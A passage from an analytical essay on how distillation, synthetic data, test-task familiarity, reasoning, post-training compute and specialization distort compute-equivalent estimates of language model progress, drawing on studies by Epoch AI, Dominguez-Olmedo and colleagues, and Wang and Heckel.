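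If scoring 97% as high as BERT counts as a match, DistilBERT's compute equivalent is about equal to BERT's training compute. That is 33 times the compute used to train DistilBERT, so the fold error is about 33. If BERT scored 80% on a test, DistilBERT would score 77.6%. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, that drop corresponds to a factor of 1.5 in compute, so accounting for it would reduce the fold error to about 22.

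Including the teacher's compute removes nearly all of the error. Training both models took 103% of BERT's compute, for slightly less performance than BERT alone. The student's 3% may also be too low, because it may leave out the predictions BERT had to make for the student to learn from. A prediction takes two operations per parameter, compared with six for training. For a student with 60% of the teacher's parameters, the teacher's predictions therefore add 2/(6 × 0.6), or 56%, to the student's training compute. If they were left out, the true figure is 4.7%.

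The same accounting applies to recent models. DeepSeek trained small Qwen models on the outputs of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. One Epoch AI table lists DeepSeek-R1 at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes in the table that the Qwen2.5 math models DeepSeek started from were trained on 18 trillion tokens, like the general Qwen2.5 models.

| Student | Compute without the teacher | Compute with the teacher | Increase |
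|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 3% of BERT's | 103% of BERT's | 34-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 6-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 26-fold |

The increase shows how much compute is missing from the student's own figure. The fold error is as large as this increase only if the student matches its teacher. The table also assigns all of the teacher's compute to one student. If ten students shared BERT's compute equally, DistilBERT's total would be 13% of BERT's, still a nearly eightfold saving.

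Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to train on. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known example of models trained on it. Writing the text also takes compute. If the teacher has twelve times as many parameters as the student, the same ratio of two to six means that writing a token takes four times as much compute as training on it once. The student's disclosed compute is then only a fifth of the total, even excluding the compute used to train the teacher. If the student trains on the text four times, its share rises to half.

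Microsoft's developer multiplier of 60.5 is about 12 times Meta's, which gives a rough ceiling for the error from synthetic data in the Phi models. The true error is probably smaller, since Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning and engineering skill alongside datasets and teacher models as possible sources of a developer's advantage. Synthetic data also can't explain all of the fast progress measured. Epoch AI notes that some studies that try to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still find very high rates of progress.

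### Whether distilled models belong in the test

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis, but Scher included them. Scher was measuring how little compute developers need to catch up. Developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones, so gains from distillation count as progress for that purpose. This argument is weaker when the owner of the teacher model restricts access to it.

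Distilled models are hard to exclude in practice because developers often don't disclose which models are distilled. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3 from GPT-4.5, and that they don't know how much synthetic data should disqualify a model. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best-documented cases, was partly distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5, as Ho and Berg (2025) mention in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Even if that teacher had used as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, counting its compute would only halve DeepSeek-V3's advantage over Llama 3.1-405B, from nearly twelvefold to nearly sixfold.

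Including or excluding distilled models hardly affects the overall trend. When Ho and colleagues put them back in, their central estimate of the yearly fall in compute went from sixfold to about fivefold. But the choice can change the estimate for a single model by a factor of 30.

A distilled model's disclosed compute leaves out the teacher's compute, which contributed to its score. This makes the model a poor test of the conversion, though it is still a fair test of how much compute a developer needs when a teacher is available. The simplest solution is to give such models two compute figures, with and without the teacher, and to calculate the fold error for both.

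### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any of the benchmark's questions. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the title phrase for any practice that applies knowledge of the test during training. For example, Alibaba included instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, and Google and Meta chose the training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing the benchmark scores that different mixtures produced.

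Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions get into the training data and the model can memorize them. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, researchers added copies of the MATH test set to the web text used to train small models. A single copy brought the loss below the floor for uncontaminated text.

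To measure the effect of training on the test task, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with known compute, divided into those from before and after November 2023. They fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is pretraining compute, c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above chance, and r is the chance score. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

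They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. This training used about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice tests for the multiple-choice benchmarks, and about 600,000 worked problems for mathematics. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which improved only a little.

| Benchmark | Reduction in the newer models' advantage | Remaining advantage |
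|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GSM8K | about 100% | not significant |
| GPQA, MuSR | about 100% | not significant |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40% | not significant |
| MATH Level 5 | 33% | significant |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | significant |

Another measure of progress, the area between the best scores at each level of compute before and after the cutoff, shrank sixfold.

The newer models' original advantage on MMLU was 15.3% of the gap between the best and worst scores. MMLU scores started to rise above chance at about 10^22 FLOP, and the largest training run in the sample used about 80 times that. If scores rose steadily with log compute over that range, the advantage was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 80^0.153, or roughly 2. On GSM8K, the original advantage was 25% of the gap, which gives a factor of roughly 3 if the same range of compute applies.

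The two groups of models are about eleven months apart on average. If recipes had become three times as efficient each year, the newer models should have kept a 2.7-fold advantage after the extra training. By the same rough conversion, the published standard errors are consistent with an advantage of at most about 1.1-fold on MMLU and 1.4-fold on GSM8K. So on these two benchmarks, nearly all of the apparent gain in efficiency came from familiarity with the task.

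For multiple-choice questions, there is good evidence that the extra training revealed knowledge the older models already had rather than teaching them new knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested models on MMLU without showing them a lettered list of options, by checking which answer each model rated as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models' advantage disappeared without any extra training. When the researchers added lettered options to two benchmarks that don't normally use them, a large advantage appeared. They have no similar check for GSM8K, so the extra training may have taught the older models some mathematics.

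The advantage that remained on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 could reflect real progress on harder material, or the extra training could have been a poor match for these tests. The training examples mostly had four options per question, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining advantage fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

The most useful result for known-case tests is that equal preparation made scores much easier to predict from compute. Among the older models, compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the extra training and 95% after training on 64,000 examples. Much of the apparent difference between recipes may therefore be a difference in preparation.

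### The same effect in reasoning models

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended this work to models already fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. They first used reinforcement learning on one solved problem to teach each model the format. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

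Before this preparation, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, though the versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead. This suggests that distillation from a strong teacher adds ability that practice with the test doesn't.

A check on held-out questions gave nearly the same scores, which eases the concern that training on the test questions is cheating. Wang and Heckel did not strictly replicate the earlier study, because they compared base models with fine-tuned versions of the same models instead of older models with newer ones. They also found a weakness in the earlier study's method. With ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the same model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the fine-tuning dataset.

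The test-by-test scores in *Breaking Barriers* (2025) include an extreme case of unfamiliarity. One base model scored 81% on GSM8K but only 8% on MATH-500, which rose to 77% after reinforcement learning. At the MMLU-Pro slope, that improvement would correspond to about 45,000 times the compute. The base model clearly had some mathematical ability already, so the 8% probably reflects trouble with the format more than the difficulty of the problems.

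Familiarity with a task is still useful to someone who uses a model without training it further, and it is reasonable to count it as part of a recipe. But that familiarity may not carry over to tasks outside the index. A compute equivalent that depends on it is weak evidence of how the model would compare on those tasks.

### Benchmarks that developers report

Ho and colleagues tested for a related problem within the ECI. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated model capabilities separately from the optimized-for benchmarks and from the rest. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average. At k = 0.168, that difference corresponds to a factor of exp(0.12/0.168), or about 2, in compute.

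Chance could explain the difference. When the benchmarks were repeatedly divided into two random groups, the gap was often as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so the result is not statistically significant. But a test with about 20 benchmarks can't rule out a substantial effect. If the average p-value of 0.22 is two-sided and the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.3 units, which corresponds to a factor of 6.

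The test could also miss much of the effect of training on the test task. Practice with multiple-choice questions helps on any benchmark that uses them, whether or not developers report results on it, so it would raise scores in both groups and leave the gap between them unchanged. The test could instead overstate the effect, because developers may choose to report the benchmarks on which their models already do well.

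If the 0.12 units are real, the error in the full index is smaller than a factor of 2, because the index also includes unreported benchmarks. If reported and unreported benchmarks had equal weight, the error would be a factor of about 1.4, which is below the noise floor for any single model. It could still matter when comparing a developer that targets benchmarks heavily with one that doesn't.

### Reasoning

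Developers train reasoning models mainly with reinforcement learning, which rewards chains of thought that lead to correct answers. This raises the score with nearly the same pretraining, but the model performs many more operations each time someone uses it.

Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, o1. They fitted an S-curve to the compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models and found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. Dividing that figure by GPT-4o's compute gave a factor of about 9 on GPQA, and results for other OpenAI models and mathematics tests were around 10. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

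The ECI scores provide a separate check, at k = 0.168:

| Pair | Gap in capability | Factor implied by the ECI | Ho and Berg's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 (high effort) | 0.51 | 21 | about 9 on GPQA |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64,000-token thinking budget) | 0.25 | 4.4 | about 10 |

Each ECI figure is within a factor of about 2.3 of the benchmark-based estimate, one above and one below. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. An analyst who used the ECI to estimate o1's training compute from GPT-4o's would therefore be wrong by a factor of roughly 20.

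The benchmark-based figures may be too low because the S-curve, like the ECI's pooled slope, counts gains from later models' better recipes as gains from compute. It therefore reaches o1's score at too little compute.

A more basic objection is that the compute equivalent may describe a training run nobody could carry out. Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text for a run many times larger than the biggest existing ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency. That seems right for tasks that no amount of ordinary pretraining would teach. The factor is easier to interpret on GPQA, where larger models do steadily better without reasoning.

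### One set of weights with two compute equivalents

Users can switch extended thinking on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both settings use the same weights, so the true ratio of training compute between them is exactly 1. This makes the comparison an unusually clean test, even though Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's compute.

Ho and Berg found that training and extra thinking contributed about equally to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Splitting the tenfold factor equally gives about 3.2 for each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute equivalent is therefore about three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thinking off, and about ten times with thinking on. The fold error of about 3 between the two settings comes entirely from thinking time, which increased the number of output tokens 10- to 20-fold.

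An open model with the same kind of switch would be a better test case, because the analyst could also compare both equivalents with the model's disclosed compute. But Ho and Berg had too few results from the Qwen and DeepSeek families to fit a reliable curve for either.

Some analysts see no error here, because they consider reasoning a real algorithmic improvement, much as the transformer was. This is a good argument for the gains that come from training, but the gains from thinking time require extra compute for every answer. Training compute used to be a reasonable guide to the compute a capability requires, but for reasoning models it leaves out a growing share. Comparing models with reasoning off, or at the same number of output tokens, would separate the two kinds of gain.

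### Post-training compute

Reinforcement learning also uses training compute that a 6ND estimate of pretraining compute excludes. The amounts vary widely, and only the first figure in this table comes directly from a developer's disclosure.

| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Error from leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 1.002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% to 21% | 1.1 to 1.2 |
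| o1 | probably under 20% | under 1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 100% | 1.1 to 2 |

The DeepSeek-R1 range comes from comparing Epoch AI's two compute figures for the model with DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, assuming the whole difference is post-training. The Grok 4 range spans the limits Epoch AI used in its estimate.

Adding the missing compute for these models would correct only a small part of the error. Even doubling total compute would remove only a factor of 2, while the ECI gap between GPT-4o and o1 implies a factor of 21. The rest comes from thinking time and from how much the extra training improves the model per operation.

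The omission is likely to matter more for newer models. OpenAI increased reasoning training about tenfold between o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calculates that if reasoning training grew tenfold every few months, it would reach the level of the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then slow to that of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, a model's parameter and token counts are no longer enough to make it a known case.

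The errors from reasoning and from test familiarity shouldn't be multiplied. Wang and Heckel's results suggest that reinforcement learning raises mathematics scores partly by making models familiar with the tests, so the two factors measure some of the same improvement.

### Specialization

A model's compute equivalent also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. For example, Claude models are relatively strong at fixing software (SWE-bench Verified), while Gemini models are relatively strong at identifying where photographs were taken (GeoBench). Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for programming and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

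The ECI formula can convert such a difference into compute. Suppose a model's overall capability predicts a score of 50% on a benchmark, but it gets 60%. The log-odds of its score are then 0.41 higher than predicted, and dividing by the benchmark's slope converts this surplus into index points. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the surplus is 5 points, or a factor of 3.5 in compute at 4.0 points per factor of e. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it is 1.9 points, or a factor of 1.6. Benchmarks with gentler slopes can therefore distort a compute equivalent more. Averaging reduces the distortion, so in an index of ten equally weighted benchmarks, the WeirdML surplus would raise the compute equivalent by only about 14%.

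The error is larger when many of the benchmarks test a model's specialty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain from reasoning was four times as large on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition, as on GPQA, so choosing one of these common tests over the other changes the compute equivalent fourfold. Ho and Berg also found that about a tenth of benchmarks showed essentially no gain from reasoning. GeoBench and a creative-writing test were among those that showed little or no gain. Mathematics and programming answers are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

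Training for one skill can also lower scores elsewhere. One model in *Breaking Barriers* rose from 46% to 80% on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning but fell from 61% to 34% on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks. If the MMLU-Pro slope applied to both, the model's compute equivalent would rise about 80-fold on mathematics and fall about 26-fold on law. These figures are only illustrative, because the slope comes from a different benchmark. The model also probably didn't forget that much law. On TabFact, which asks whether a statement agrees with a table, it fell from 64% to 7%, far below chance, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Another model in the same data improved on 15 of 16 tasks, so gains are not always narrow.

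Specialization distorts estimates of overall progress much less. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The yearly rise in frontier capability had a median of 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Estimates for individual models are less reliable because they don't average out strengths and weaknesses across developers. For a single model, it is safer to calculate separate compute equivalents for programming, mathematics and vision, as Ruan and colleagues' task-specific method allows, and to avoid relying on any single figure if they differ widely.
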